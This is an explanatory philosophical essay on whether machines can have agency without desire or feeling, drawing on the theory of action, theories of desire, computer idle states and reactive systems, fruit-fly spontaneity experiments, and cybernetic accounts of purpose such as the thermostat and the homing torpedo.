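# Can a Machine Act Without Desire or Feeling? Agents and Inert Computation Compared

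## The question and its key terms

Agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers have mostly explained it in terms of the mind, saying that a person acts because she wants something and has some idea of how to get it. This account fits computers badly. A computer can store more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still sit idle until somebody types a command, whereas a hungry dog looks for food without being told to. The obvious explanation is that the dog wants something and the computer does not. But if wanting requires feelings, or at least a living body, it is unclear why a machine with neither would ever do anything.

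The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines an agent as anything that acts in an environment, and its examples include dogs, robots, wind and gravity. That definition is too broad to raise the puzzle, since nobody wonders what goals the wind has. The puzzle concerns agents in a narrower sense, as systems that act on their surroundings in pursuit of goals. Theories disagree about what else an agent needs, and much of the disagreement is about desire.

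### The argument from desire

Spelled out in steps, the suspicion about computers runs as follows.

1. Anything that acts does so because it desires something.
2. Anything that desires something has feelings (or, in another version, is alive).
3. A computer has no feelings and is not alive.
4. So a computer never acts.

The conclusion follows if "desire" means the same thing in steps 1 and 2, but it probably doesn't. When people claim that every action springs from a desire, they usually mean by "desire" whatever in a person moves her to act. Someone who fills in her tax return must in some sense want it done, however little she feels about it. This is functional desire, an internal state that moves a system to bring something about, whether or not the system feels anything. Philip Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account of this kind, which defines desire by its role alongside belief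 in producing action, without reference to any particular feeling.

Step 2 is appealing because of a different kind of desire, felt desire, such as thirst or a craving for a cigarette. These are experiences, so something with no experiences could not have them. Felt desire requires sentience more or less by definition, since sentience is the capacity for felt experience, above all for states that feel good or bad.

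The argument has a problem whichever meaning of "desire" it uses throughout. If "desire" means functional desire, step 1 is close to a truism, but step 2 becomes the claim that nothing without feelings could have an internal state that moves it toward a result, and that needs evidence. If it means felt desire, step 2 is safe, but step 1 implies that nobody ever acts without some craving or attraction, and the tax return example counts against that. A defender might answer that a faint dread of the fine is always there in the background. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim about what drives behaviour, and there is evidence from brain-injured patients and laboratory animals that wanting and feeling can occur separately.

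Another version of the argument replaces feeling with life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Barandiaran and colleagues hold that even a minimal agent must regulate its own interactions with its environment and maintain itself by metabolism, which bacteria do and artificial systems so far do not. This version reaches the conclusion without mentioning desire, so the double meaning of "desire" does not affect it. It still needs an explanation of why metabolism in particular should determine whether a system acts.

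### Hume and the standard theory of action

Step 1 is an old idea. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reasoning, he thought, either traces relations between ideas, as mathematics does, or works out from experience what causes what. Mathematics doesn't move anyone by itself. A merchant totals his accounts because he wants to know what sum will settle his debts. Nor does knowledge of causes, since someone who is indifferent to both a cause and its effect won't be moved by learning that one produces the other. Hume concluded that the impulse to act has to come from a passion, his word for desires and emotions alike, and that reason, which he called "the slave of the passions", then directs that impulse toward the means of satisfying it.

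An idle computer looks a good deal like Humean reason without any passions. It can calculate and store facts about causes and effects, but none of this moves it to do one thing rather than another. Hume's argument only establishes that information and inference need something else to produce action, which leaves open whether that something must be a feeling. His text gives some support to each answer. He traces our aversions and propensities to "the prospect of pain or pleasure", which an unfeeling machine cannot have. Yet a few paragraphs later he describes calm desires, such as kindness to children and the love of life. He allows these desires a little emotion, so they are not examples of wholly unfelt desire, but he says people know them more by their effects than by any sensation and therefore mistake them for reason.

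The standard theory of action is the modern development of Hume's view. The American philosopher Donald Davidson laid its groundwork in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), where he describes his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" as a reaction against the then widespread doctrine that a person's reasons cannot cause what she does. If a woman flips a switch because she wants the room lit and believes that the switch will light it, her want and belief make sense of the action from her point of view. According to the standard theory, they also cause it. In general, the theory holds that something is an intentional action if and only if the right mental states cause it in the right way.

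The words "in the right way" are meant to rule out cases like one Davidson describes. A climber holding another man on a rope intends to rid himself of the weight by loosening his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips open. His mental state caused the movement he intended, but the movement happened to him rather than being something he did. Davidson had once looked forward to a full statement of the conditions for intentional action, but he later concluded that freedom to act cannot be defined without the notion of intention.

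Feeling plays no part in the standard theory. In that theory, a desire causes an action and makes sense of it, so the theory supports step 1 only in the functional sense. It does require mental states with contents that can serve as premises in reasoning about what to do. Whether a machine could have such states depends on what having them involves. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires wherever doing so yields successful predictions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no obvious obstacle to artificial agents on that approach. Realists also require the right internal states, which makes it far from obvious whether a machine could be an agent. Davidson was stricter than most and thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, which would rule out the hungry dog.

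Some philosophers also reject step 1. They hold that an agent can start an action for no reason and with no prior intention, and that this power is the real source of agency. This is a minority view, and critics object that it doesn't explain how the agent controls the action.

### Direction of fit

If beliefs and desires both help to cause actions, we need a way to tell them apart. Philosophers usually do this by direction of fit, meaning that beliefs should match the world, while desires move an agent to make the world match them. The idea goes back to the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who described a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket differs from his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if it differs from the detective's record, the mistake is in the record.

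Michael Smith tried to turn the image into a definition, which *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes and then criticizes. Roughly, a person's belief that it is dry tends to disappear when they seem to perceive that it is not dry, while a desire that it be dry tends to survive the same perception and dispose them to make it dry.

Smith's definition does not mention feeling either. A car's navigation program seems to meet it, because the program's stored position behaves like a belief and its stored destination like a desire. When a satellite reading conflicts with the stored position, the program replaces the position. When the reading puts the car off its route, the program keeps the destination and calculates a new route.

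Sobel and Copp's objections suggest that one should not make too much of this. An experienced driver on a hot road sees what look like puddles ahead but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Smith could require that she take the perception to be accurate, but that is already a belief, and belief is what he set out to explain. Some desires also behave like beliefs. A fair-weather fan wants her team to win, but she loses that desire once the team starts losing. Sobel and Copp argue that it doesn't help to say instead that a belief *ought* to give way to the facts, because this requires a prior distinction between a state's being true and its being satisfied.

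A well-made navigation program discards readings that are probably noise, much as in the example of the driver's puddles. Saying that the program "takes a reading to be accurate" credits it with a belief before the test has been applied. Direction of fit helps distinguish goals from records in a system that has both, but it is much less useful for finding out whether the system has any goals.

### Three theories of desire

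Philosophers have several theories of what desire is, not only of how it differs from belief. In *Desire*, Timothy Schroeder (2006) sorts the naturalistic ones into three groups, according to whether they centre on action, pleasure or learning.

The most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), treats it as a disposition to act. In the crudest version, to desire a thing is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about, which wrongly implies that a woman with a stutter desires to stutter. A better version adds belief, so that to desire a thing is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. This version also has counterexamples. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault may become disposed to serve that way, even though she doesn't want to double-fault.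 Ruth Millikan and David Papineau answer this case by appealing to biological function. On their view, a desire is a state whose function is to produce actions, and the player's disposition does not have the function of producing double faults.

A machine can in principle satisfy the dispositional version, as long as something in it can play the role of belief. The functional version is harder to apply. An animal's states get their functions from its evolutionary history, whereas the nearest equivalent in a machine comes from its designer. A critic can then ask whether the machine has a goal of its own or merely one assigned by a designer or observer.

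**Desire as a tendency to pleasure.** On this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. A machine without sentience therefore has no desires. This supports step 2, but the theory also undermines step 1. Galen Strawson, who defends it, imagines beings who can feel but have no disposition to act, and thinks they would have desires. On his view, then, desire can exist without action. Other philosophers adopt the theory because they think people sometimes act purely on the judgement that something is good, without the enjoyment or eager anticipation that goes with desire. On their view, action can also exist without desire, which contradicts step 1. Anyone who uses the pleasure theory for the whole argument must show separately that pleasure and displeasure are behind every action.

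**Desire as a link to reward learning.** Schroeder proposes that to desire a thing is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, the unconscious process by which rewards adjust later behaviour. In people, the brain's dopamine system carries out this process. He holds that pleasure is one of the system's effects and not part of desire itself. He reaches the theory by asking which single brain structure lies behind the familiar signs of desire. It has the strange consequence that a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them, minding the clouds, or being moved to do anything about the weather. Because the theory allows desire in a creature that by its nature can neither move nor feel, it does not rule out desire in a computer. A program that represents outcomes and adjusts itself by reward would be a serious candidate for having desires, though on a strict reading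 it would lose them once its engineers switched the learning off.

Other theories include holistic ones, on which a desire is anything with enough of the usual features of desire. None of this decides which theory is right, but an unfeeling machine lacks desires on only some of them. The leading theory that rules out desire in such a machine also allows desire and action to occur separately.

### Agency, life, sentience and intelligence

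The original argument is tempting partly because people and dogs act, live, feel and solve problems, so it takes effort to see these four properties as separate. Strawson's motionless beings would have sentience without agency. Intelligence can also occur without agency. Programs that recognise handwritten digits or predict the structure of proteins solve hard problems, but researchers do not usually call them agents, because they only predict and classify. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed the reverse of Strawson's case, a very powerful optimiser with no sentience. An optimiser is a system that pushes some part of the world toward states that rank high on a given measure. Barandiaran and colleagues dispute whether life and agency can be separated.

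Agency itself may not be one thing either. Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, both at the University of Michigan, decline to look for a single definition. In a working paper that they updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, propose seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Representation: detecting and representing the environment, its own state and the behaviours open to it.
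2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, or a measure of value, and spending internal resources on them.
3. Expectation: assigning expected values to the available behaviours.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting behaviour on the basis of those values or other criteria.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when results differ from expectations and revising the expectations.
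7. Autonomy: doing all this more or less without outside control.

A motion-sensitive light switch barely counts as an agent, since it only starts a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva has a somewhat stronger claim. It has no proper nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself. Chai and Railton put a robot vacuum cleaner in the same low range, because it can learn a map of the room and turn itself on when dust builds up. They see little reason to deny that both are agents to some degree. A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path as the larva, but nothing inside the grain organises its movement around a task.

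Chai and Railton do not include consciousness or emotion among the seven capacities. They treat both as further features that humans have, and leave open whether a machine would need them to match human problem-solving across the board. They think the flat claim that a computer "never acts" is badly framed, and that one should ask how much of each capacity a given computer has. This will not satisfy a determined sceptic, because the second capacity is having goals, and whether a machine really has goals was the point at issue. Their examples make it natural to describe the vacuum cleaner as having a goal, but do not show that the goal is its own.

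### Five questions

Since the theories disagree about the word "agent", it helps to ask some plainer questions about any system, living or not, before deciding what to call it.

1. **Does it start itself?** Initiation is starting an activity without a fresh instruction from outside. The idea that agents are the source of their own movement goes back to Aristotle. It may not be essential, though: according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, Kieran Setiya argues that guiding a movement can be enough for intentional agency even if one did not initiate it.

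2. **Does it correct toward a target?** Feedback is the use of a system's measured results to correct what it does next. It is a common way to get goal-directed behaviour, behaviour that keeps tending toward one outcome when circumstances change.

3. **Does it choose by predicted results?** A system can correct its errors as they arise without ever comparing possible futures. Choosing by predicted results takes something like Chai and Railton's third and fourth capacities, and it comes closest to the pairing of belief and desire in the standard theory.

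4. **Can things go well or badly for it?** A jammed printer is a nuisance to its owner, but it is not clear that anything has gone badly for the printer. A starving bacterium is at least a better candidate. Those who tie agency to life usually rest their case here.

5. **Does it feel?** This is the hardest to check from outside. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that existing AI agents have experiences, and they add that very little is understood about what experience is, what its physical basis might be, or what it contributes to thought.

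## A computer waiting for input

A desktop computer with nobody at the keyboard is less inert than it looks, although it is the obvious example of a machine that never starts anything by itself. Engineers also had to design its idle state.

### What an idle processor does

A processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. An instruction might add two numbers, copy a value or jump to another part of the program. This cycle continues as long as the processor has power and a clock signal, and no step in it amounts to waiting.

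Software therefore has to make the computer wait. When a text editor has nothing left to process, it requests the next key press from the operating system, the software that shares the machine among programs. If no key press has arrived, the operating system marks the editor as blocked and runs another program. When every program is blocked, the operating system runs a small piece of code called the idle task until there is other work. On many older machines, the idle task was an empty loop that the processor ran at full speed. Modern idle tasks use a halt instruction, which saves power by stopping the processor from fetching more instructions.

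A halted processor starts again when it receives an interrupt, a hardware signal that makes it jump to a particular routine. If someone presses a key, the resulting interrupt starts a routine that reads the key, and the operating system then marks the editor as ready to run. The editor resumes where it stopped. A network card can also raise an interrupt when data arrives. A timer can raise one without any event outside the machine. It is a circuit that counts the oscillations of a crystal and sends its signal when the count reaches a set value.

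The Linux operating system traditionally used a timer to interrupt the processor at a fixed rate, commonly between 100 and 1,000 times a second, even when there was nothing to do. At 100 times a second, that is 2.88 million interruptions in an eight-hour night. Since 2007, Linux has been able to suspend this regular tick on an idle processor and set the timer for the next job, so the processor can sleep for much longer.

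A processor with the power on carries out one instruction after another unless some instruction stops it. Its natural condition is therefore closer to activity than to inactivity, though people who wonder why a computer would ever do anything tend to assume the opposite.

### Programs that finish and programs that keep running

The classical theory of computation does not include waiting. Its basic model is the Turing machine, which the British mathematician Alan Turing devised in the 1930s. The machine reads a symbol from a tape, changes its internal state, writes a symbol and moves along the tape. A user writes the whole problem on the tape, starts the machine and reads the answer if it stops. The computer scientist Peter Wegner (1997) pointed out that such a machine cannot accept new input while it computes and cannot represent the passage of time outside it.

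A program that totals a column of figures fits this model well, but an airline reservation system doesn't, because requests keep arriving and the right response to each depends on the ones before. *On the Development of Reactive Systems* (Harel and Pnueli, 1985) treats programs like the reservation system as a separate class. In the definition Manna and Pnueli use, a reactive system maintains an ongoing interaction with its environment instead of computing a final value and terminating. Operating systems are one of their examples.

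David Harel (2009), in *Statecharts in the Making*, recalls coming to the subject while consulting on the electronics of the Lavi, an Israeli fighter aircraft. The engineers could give him the exact algorithm for measuring the distance to a target, but they had much more trouble telling him what would happen when the pilot pressed a certain button under certain conditions. By his eighth or ninth question, even the air force didn't have an answer.

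His solution was the statechart, a diagram in which boxes stand for states and arrows for the moves between them. In *STATEMATE*, Harel, Lachover and colleagues (1990) explain that a label on an arrow can give the event that triggers the move, a condition that must hold, and an action to carry out. For instance, a button press might switch the aircraft from air-to-ground to air-to-air mode, but only if the radar has not locked on to a ground target. In a statechart, waiting is drawn as a box like any other state, and the designer has to specify which events end it.

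Wegner made a bolder claim, that interactive systems can do things no Turing machine can. A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2006) rejects a version of it that Wegner defended with Dina Goldin. The post concedes that Turing's original machine does not model interaction, but argues that it can simulate the computation involved, just as it can simulate a computer with several processors. This seems right about calculation, since a Turing machine given a full record of the requests so far could work out the reservation system's next reply. But the dispute doesn't matter much for agency, where the relevant difference is how a system is connected to the world over time.

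Being connected to the outside world does not give a system goals either. Wegner's simplest interactive program endlessly repeats every message it receives. He notes that a person who knows nothing about chess could use the same trick to win half the games against two masters at once. The person would only pass each master's moves to the other, so all the chess skill would come from the masters.

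### A backup at 02:00

Suppose an office computer has a backup program that copies every recently changed file to a second disk. At first the office manager starts it by typing a command at the end of the day, and the program copies the files and stops. Later she schedules the backup, and from then on it runs at 02:00, when the building is empty. A scheduling program waits for a timer interrupt, compares the clock with its list of tasks and starts whatever is due.

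The copying code is the same in both cases. The schedule adds initiation, since nobody has to type the command any more. Whether the timer's signal is an outside stimulus, like a typed command, depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Harel and colleagues describe an early warning system that compares a sensor's readings with set limits, and they treat the timer as external to it, along with the sensor and the operator's terminal. That is reasonable for an engineering diagram. But the office computer's timer sits in the same case as its processor, and if the question is whether the whole computer starts the backup, there seems to be little reason to exclude the timer.

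However, the timer does not give the program a goal. The same line in the schedule could start a program that erased the disk. If the second disk is full at 02:00, a simple backup program writes an error message and stops, and it does the same the next night. It has no mechanism for making sure that the files are safely copied. A better program would check the copy, try again and switch to another disk if necessary. This would be feedback, and a programmer could add it just as easily to the version that the manager starts by hand. Whether a program starts itself is therefore independent of whether it pursues a goal.

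### Lovelace's objection

A sceptic will say that the manager did instruct the computer, since she wrote the line on Monday afternoon and the machine carried it out on Tuesday morning. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of this view in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

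Turing replied to Lovelace in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark fitted the machines she knew about but did not rule out later ones that could learn. If she meant that a machine can never do anything really new, Turing doubted that people would pass the same test, since nobody can be certain that their original work did not grow out of what they were taught. If she meant that machines can never surprise us, he answered that they often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect. He thought the critics were assuming that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once.

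These are good replies about novelty, but they don't quite address the idle computer. A machine could surprise its owner with every answer and still produce nothing until she typed a question. Turing addresses this more directly later in the paper, where he imagines a person injecting an idea into a machine, which responds for a while and then falls quiet "like a piano string struck by a hammer". He also compares the machine to a nuclear pile below critical size, in which a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile the disturbance grows instead, and Turing asks whether a machine could behave that way. He thinks most human minds are below the critical size, and animal minds very definitely so. He is discussing ideas rather than movement, but the comparison makes originating a matter of degree, which depends on how much follows from a given stimulus.

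Robin Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, raises a similar doubt about wanting. She accepts that computers can contain goals, but says that programmers put them there. When a printer keeps printing blank pages, nobody concludes that its software is driven to use up all the paper. Hill examines the parts of a Turing machine (its symbols, its states, the rules for moving between them and the tape) and finds nothing that could produce a goal rather than merely store one. She also rejects the idea that wanting might emerge from the machine as a whole, because she thinks people project emergent properties onto a system from outside.

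This argument may prove too much. A complete inventory of a dog's neurons and their connections would not have an entry for wanting either. The dog also did not choose its appetites, which it owes largely to evolution, so if a goal doesn't count when something else put it there, the dog has no goals. A goal that a programmer writes may well differ in an important way from one that evolution leaves behind, but the difference can't simply be that the programmer's goal came from elsewhere.

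### Agents and ordinary programs

In the 1990s the question became practical, as computer scientists started to call some programs "agents" and had to explain how these differed from other programs. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed the definitions then in use and found that some would include almost any program. They instead defined an autonomous agent as a system that is situated in and part of an environment, and that senses and acts on that environment over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it will sense later.

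Franklin and Graesser's main example of a mere program is one that runs a payroll. Its output does not normally affect what it reads next time, and it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until something calls it again. Most ordinary programs have one or both of these limitations. A spell checker that goes through a document on request is typically not an agent, while one that corrects mistakes as the user types might be. Thermostats and bacteria both qualify as agents, and Franklin and Graesser accept that a definition will have such edge cases.

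The backup program is harder to classify. When someone starts it by hand, it resembles the payroll program because it runs once and stops. But one night's copying affects what the program finds the next night, since it determines which files still need copying. The program and a scheduler that runs all the time together seem to meet nearly every condition. Franklin and Graesser describe a program called Sumpy, which looks after a Unix file system, and say that the part that backs up files may count as an agent in its own right. They also ask, without answering, whether a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month would be independent enough to meet one rival definition. It probably still would not be an agent by their own definition, because its output would not change what it reads.

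The remaining condition is that an agent pursue "its own agenda". This does not exclude the backup program, because Franklin and Graesser allow the agenda to consist of goals that another agent designed into it. They do not require the goals to be the system's own in any stricter sense. Their definition separates agents from ordinary programs by how a system is connected to its surroundings and whether it keeps running, so someone who doubts that the computer wants anything can still accept it.

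One of the definitions they discuss, by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings (1995), puts more weight on initiative. It lists four properties:

- autonomy, or operating without direct intervention and with some control over one's own actions
- social ability, or communicating with other agents
- reactivity, or responding in good time to changes in the environment
- pro-activeness

In the lecture slides *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge explains that pro-active agents show goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative, rather than simply responding to their environment.

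The 02:00 backup takes the initiative only in the weak sense that nobody prompts it. It starts because of the time, not because of any risk to the files. A program that started copying when the main disk showed signs of failure would be a better example of initiative. But one could also call that a reaction to the disk, so the line between reacting and taking the initiative is not very sharp. Wooldridge suggests picturing an agent as something like a Unix daemon, a program that runs in the background. Many daemons spend most of their time waiting for an event.

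### Fruit flies in an empty arena

Animals look very different from a computer waiting for input. A dog in an empty room gets up, sniffs around and scratches at the door without any obvious signal, though a smell or noise may have prompted it. A better test would hold an animal's surroundings constant and observe what it did.

Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, came close to this with fruit flies. They glued each fly to a tiny copper hook and attached it to a meter inside a drum 58 millimetres across, lit evenly from behind its walls. The fly could beat its wings but not go anywhere, and the meter recorded how hard it tried to turn. Thirteen flies each flew for 30 minutes in a blank white drum, where trying to turn changed nothing they could see. In two comparison groups of thirteen flies each, trying to turn rotated the scene around the fly, which was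 a single black stripe for one group and an even pattern of dashes for the other.

The researchers were testing what they call the robot hypothesis, the view that a brain converts inputs into outputs and that any variation under constant input is noise. In the simplest version, flies in the blank drum should turn at random moments, like the clicks of a Geiger counter. The flies did keep turning, in short sharp bursts, but there were too many long gaps between turns for the timing to be random in this way.

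Maye and colleagues then tried more complicated kinds of randomness. A model in which the rate of turning varied at random reproduced the long gaps but not their order. Shuffling the gaps in a fly's record removed some of the sequence's structure, which suggests that the length of one gap depended partly on earlier ones. A cascade of random processes, each driving the next, came closer to the flies' behavior, but its long-range correlations were weaker.

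Finally, they used part of each recording to forecast the rest. The forecasts improved as the forecasting models became more nonlinear, which roughly means that the effect of a small change could depend heavily on the state the fly was already in. The researchers concluded that the fly's brain contains an "initiator", a largely deterministic mechanism that operates under unstable conditions, so tiny differences soon lead to different behaviour. They suggested that evolution favoured this mechanism. Similar movement patterns are efficient for searching for scarce, scattered resources, and a female house fly that turns unpredictably is harder for a pursuing male to catch.

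This is good but limited evidence that the flies' turning had a source inside the flies. The groups were small, and the analysis left out any fly with fewer than 300 turns. The blank drum removed visual changes but not every sensation, and the researchers did not control sounds. The flies were in the air throughout, so the experiment shows activity continuing without a prompt, not starting from rest. Maye and colleagues presume that the flies were highly motivated to escape, but they measured neither motivation nor feeling.

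Flies behave spontaneously when walking as well as when tethered to hooks. In *Collective action or individual choice*, Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021) studied flies walking through a T-shaped maze with one bright and one dark arm. About 70 percent chose the bright arm and the rest chose the dark one. Biologists had treated the attraction to light as a model of rigid behaviour, but Steymans and colleagues argue that it also has a spontaneous component, along with stable differences between individual flies.

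The office computer at night wakes for an interrupt, deals with it and halts, whereas flies, according to Maye and colleagues, are "more than simple input/output machines". But this is only one way to set up a computer, and their own study includes a program that acts without input. The program is a simulated fly with three linked generators, one of which drives the other two, which control left and right turns. When the researchers removed all its sensory input, it still produced turns.

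The simulation failed in a subtler way. With one set of parameters, its output looked like a fly's but lacked the nonlinear signature, and with another, it had the signature but no longer looked like a fly's. This counts against the model with the settings the researchers tried, but it doesn't show that no program could do better, and Maye and colleagues don't claim it does. They say that suitable models can be fairly simple and recommend building something like the initiator into artificial agents.

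Flies also have something like the 02:00 timer. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* describes tethered flies that walked on an air-cushioned ball for many days and kept a daily rhythm of activity and sleep. Fruit flies have an internal molecular clock. If this clock gets a fly moving in the morning, we can't dismiss the computer's timer merely because it is a clock.

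The fly and the office computer seem to differ in the built-in source of their activity, but not in kind, as far as starting goes. The fly is active by default, whereas engineers made idling the default for office computers because a machine that ran tasks nobody had requested would waste electricity and irritate its owner. If they replaced the idle task with a loop that drove a set of wheels in a fly-like pattern, the machine would move constantly but would not obviously be any closer to wanting something. The purpose of the activity is a more promising difference, since a fly that never finds food will starve, while the office computer loses nothing by sitting idle all night.

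## A thermostat and a homing torpedo

If we say that a fly moves about to find food, we explain its movement by a meal it has not had yet and may never have. By the 1940s, scientists generally distrusted such explanations because they seemed to make the future cause the present. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that science needs the idea of purpose and can have it without backward causation. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that could predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

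"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) proposed, roughly, that a purposeful machine responds to its current distance from its goal. That distance is a fact about the present, so it can cause the machine's next action in the ordinary way.

### Purpose as correction

The paper considers only an object's inputs and outputs, and ignores what the object is made of. It sorts behaviour by four questions, each asked only if the answer to the previous one was yes.

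| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active | Passive, like a thrown object or a soaring bird |
| Can one interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful | Random, like a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour on the way? | Feedback, like a homing torpedo | Non-feedback, like a snake striking at a frog |
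| Does the object extrapolate the goal's path? | Predictive, like a cat running to where a mouse will be | Non-predictive, like an amoeba following a source |

In this scheme, a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A clock's makers had a purpose, but the clock has no goal, because its hands don't move toward any final condition. A gun serves the purposes of whoever fires it, but it has no goal either, since it works just as well for shooting at random.

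A homing torpedo is different because the seeking is part of how it works. It might have a microphone on each side, for example, and steer toward whichever side picks up more propeller noise. If the ship turns, the balance of noise changes and the torpedo turns too. Each turn affects the next reading, and the torpedo steers so as to reduce whatever error is left. Engineers call this negative feedback. (In positive feedback, part of a machine's output returns to the input and adds to the signal, as in some amplifiers, so nothing gets corrected.)

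Negative feedback can go wrong when a machine overshoots its target, swings back, and overshoots by more each time, until it misses altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. These patients show no obvious disturbance at rest, but when they try to bring a glass of water to their lips, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They presumably want to drink as much as anyone else does, but they can't correct the movement properly. Wanting a result is therefore different from being able to steer toward it, which raises the question of whether steering can also occur without wanting.

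### One heater, with and without a thermostat

Suppose a room warms by 0.2°C a minute when its heater is on and cools by 0.1°C a minute when it is off. A timer that runs the heater for 20 minutes and leaves it off for 40 will hold the temperature steady from hour to hour, since the room gains 4°C and then loses 4°C. A thermostat that switches the heater on at 19.5°C and off at 20.5°C does equally well, running it for 5 minutes in every 15, which is also a third of the time.

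Now somebody opens a window, and the room loses an extra 0.1°C a minute. It gains only 0.1°C a minute with the heater on and loses 0.2°C with it off. The timer keeps to the same schedule, so each hour the room gains 2°C, loses 8°C and ends up 6°C colder. The thermostat has no information about the window either, but the temperature now takes 10 minutes to climb from one switching point to the other and 5 to fall back. The heater therefore runs for two thirds of the time, and the room stays near 20°C.

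The thermostat can offset only so much heat loss. The heater adds 0.3°C a minute, and the room loses 0.1°C a minute even with the window shut. If an open door cooled the room by more than another 0.2°C a minute, the thermostat would keep the heater on continuously and the room would still get colder.

The timer and the thermostat are equal in their ability to initiate action, but only the thermostat uses feedback. In a simple model, a strip made of two metals bends as it cools and closes an electrical contact. The thermostat doesn't feel cold when this happens. If its setting counts as a functional desire, the thermostat is a counterexample to the claim that anything with desires has feelings.

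### Taylor's objections

The American philosopher Richard Taylor thought that this account counted too many things as purposeful. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) noted that the 1943 definition of behaviour covers a motionless object with other things moving around it. The definition of a goal is not much stricter. It requires a definite "correlation" with something else, and Taylor observed that things are correlated, in the ordinary sense, if they stand in some mutual relation. A driverless car that rolls into a fence with its engine running has reached a definite relation to the fence. Only the condition that the behaviour can be interpreted as directed to a goal rules out the fence as the car's goal, and Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that this wording was vague. Taylor also suspected that nobody could identify the goal of an inanimate object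 without tacitly relying on human purposes.

His other main objection concerns targets that do not exist. A woman may search the whole house for a key that fell down a drain last week. Her search has a purpose, although no key is sending her signals and she will never reach the final condition of holding it. Similarly, a torpedo in an empty stretch of sea may circle and listen exactly as it would with a ship nearby. If having a purpose requires a relation to an actual object, neither the woman nor the torpedo has a purpose.

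The torpedo case has a fairly easy repair, which is to say that the torpedo would turn toward a ship if one came within range. That is true even when the sea is empty. The repair works less well for an explorer looking for the fountain of youth, since nothing could ever turn up to correct her course. Her idea of the fountain guides her. An older definition, from Perry's 1917 paper *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, handles her case better because it ties purpose to the agent's expectation, and people can expect things that are not there.

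*Philosophy of Science* published Taylor's criticism, Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, and Taylor's rejoinder in a single 1950 issue. Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. They also complained that he had never said what he took purpose to be, and that this weakened his criticisms. Taylor agreed that he had not said what purpose was, but he did not accept that this weakened his criticisms. He granted that they had cleared up some of the difficulties, then offered his own account in terms of belief and desire.

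This brings back the first step of the argument from desire, but in a form that may not help a sceptic about machines. Taylor used "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him counts as having believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. He used "desire" in much the same way. If having beliefs and desires requires so little, Taylor would need a reason other than the torpedo's lack of conscious experience to deny that it has them.

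### Why a marble is not an agent

The constant rates in the heater example were a simplification. A real room loses heat more slowly as it gets colder, so the room with the timer would eventually level off at some lower temperature. After any brief disturbance, it would drift back to that temperature without a thermostat. Similarly, a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and if someone nudges it, it rolls back.

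Hardly anyone thinks that the marble is pursuing the bottom of the bowl, but it is surprisingly hard to say why not. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel made the best-known attempt. As Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains, Nagel rejected the view that goals always require intentions, and also the view that they require a controlling program. He held that a system is goal-directed because of the way its parts are organised, and that it shows this by two properties:

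- plasticity, meaning that it can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points
- persistence, meaning that it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal

Nagel's example was the water content of the blood, which the body keeps at about 90 percent. When there is too much water, the kidneys remove it faster, and when there is too little, the muscles release more. Biologists still use his two properties. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) calls them the signature features of goal-directed systems, but the marble also has both.

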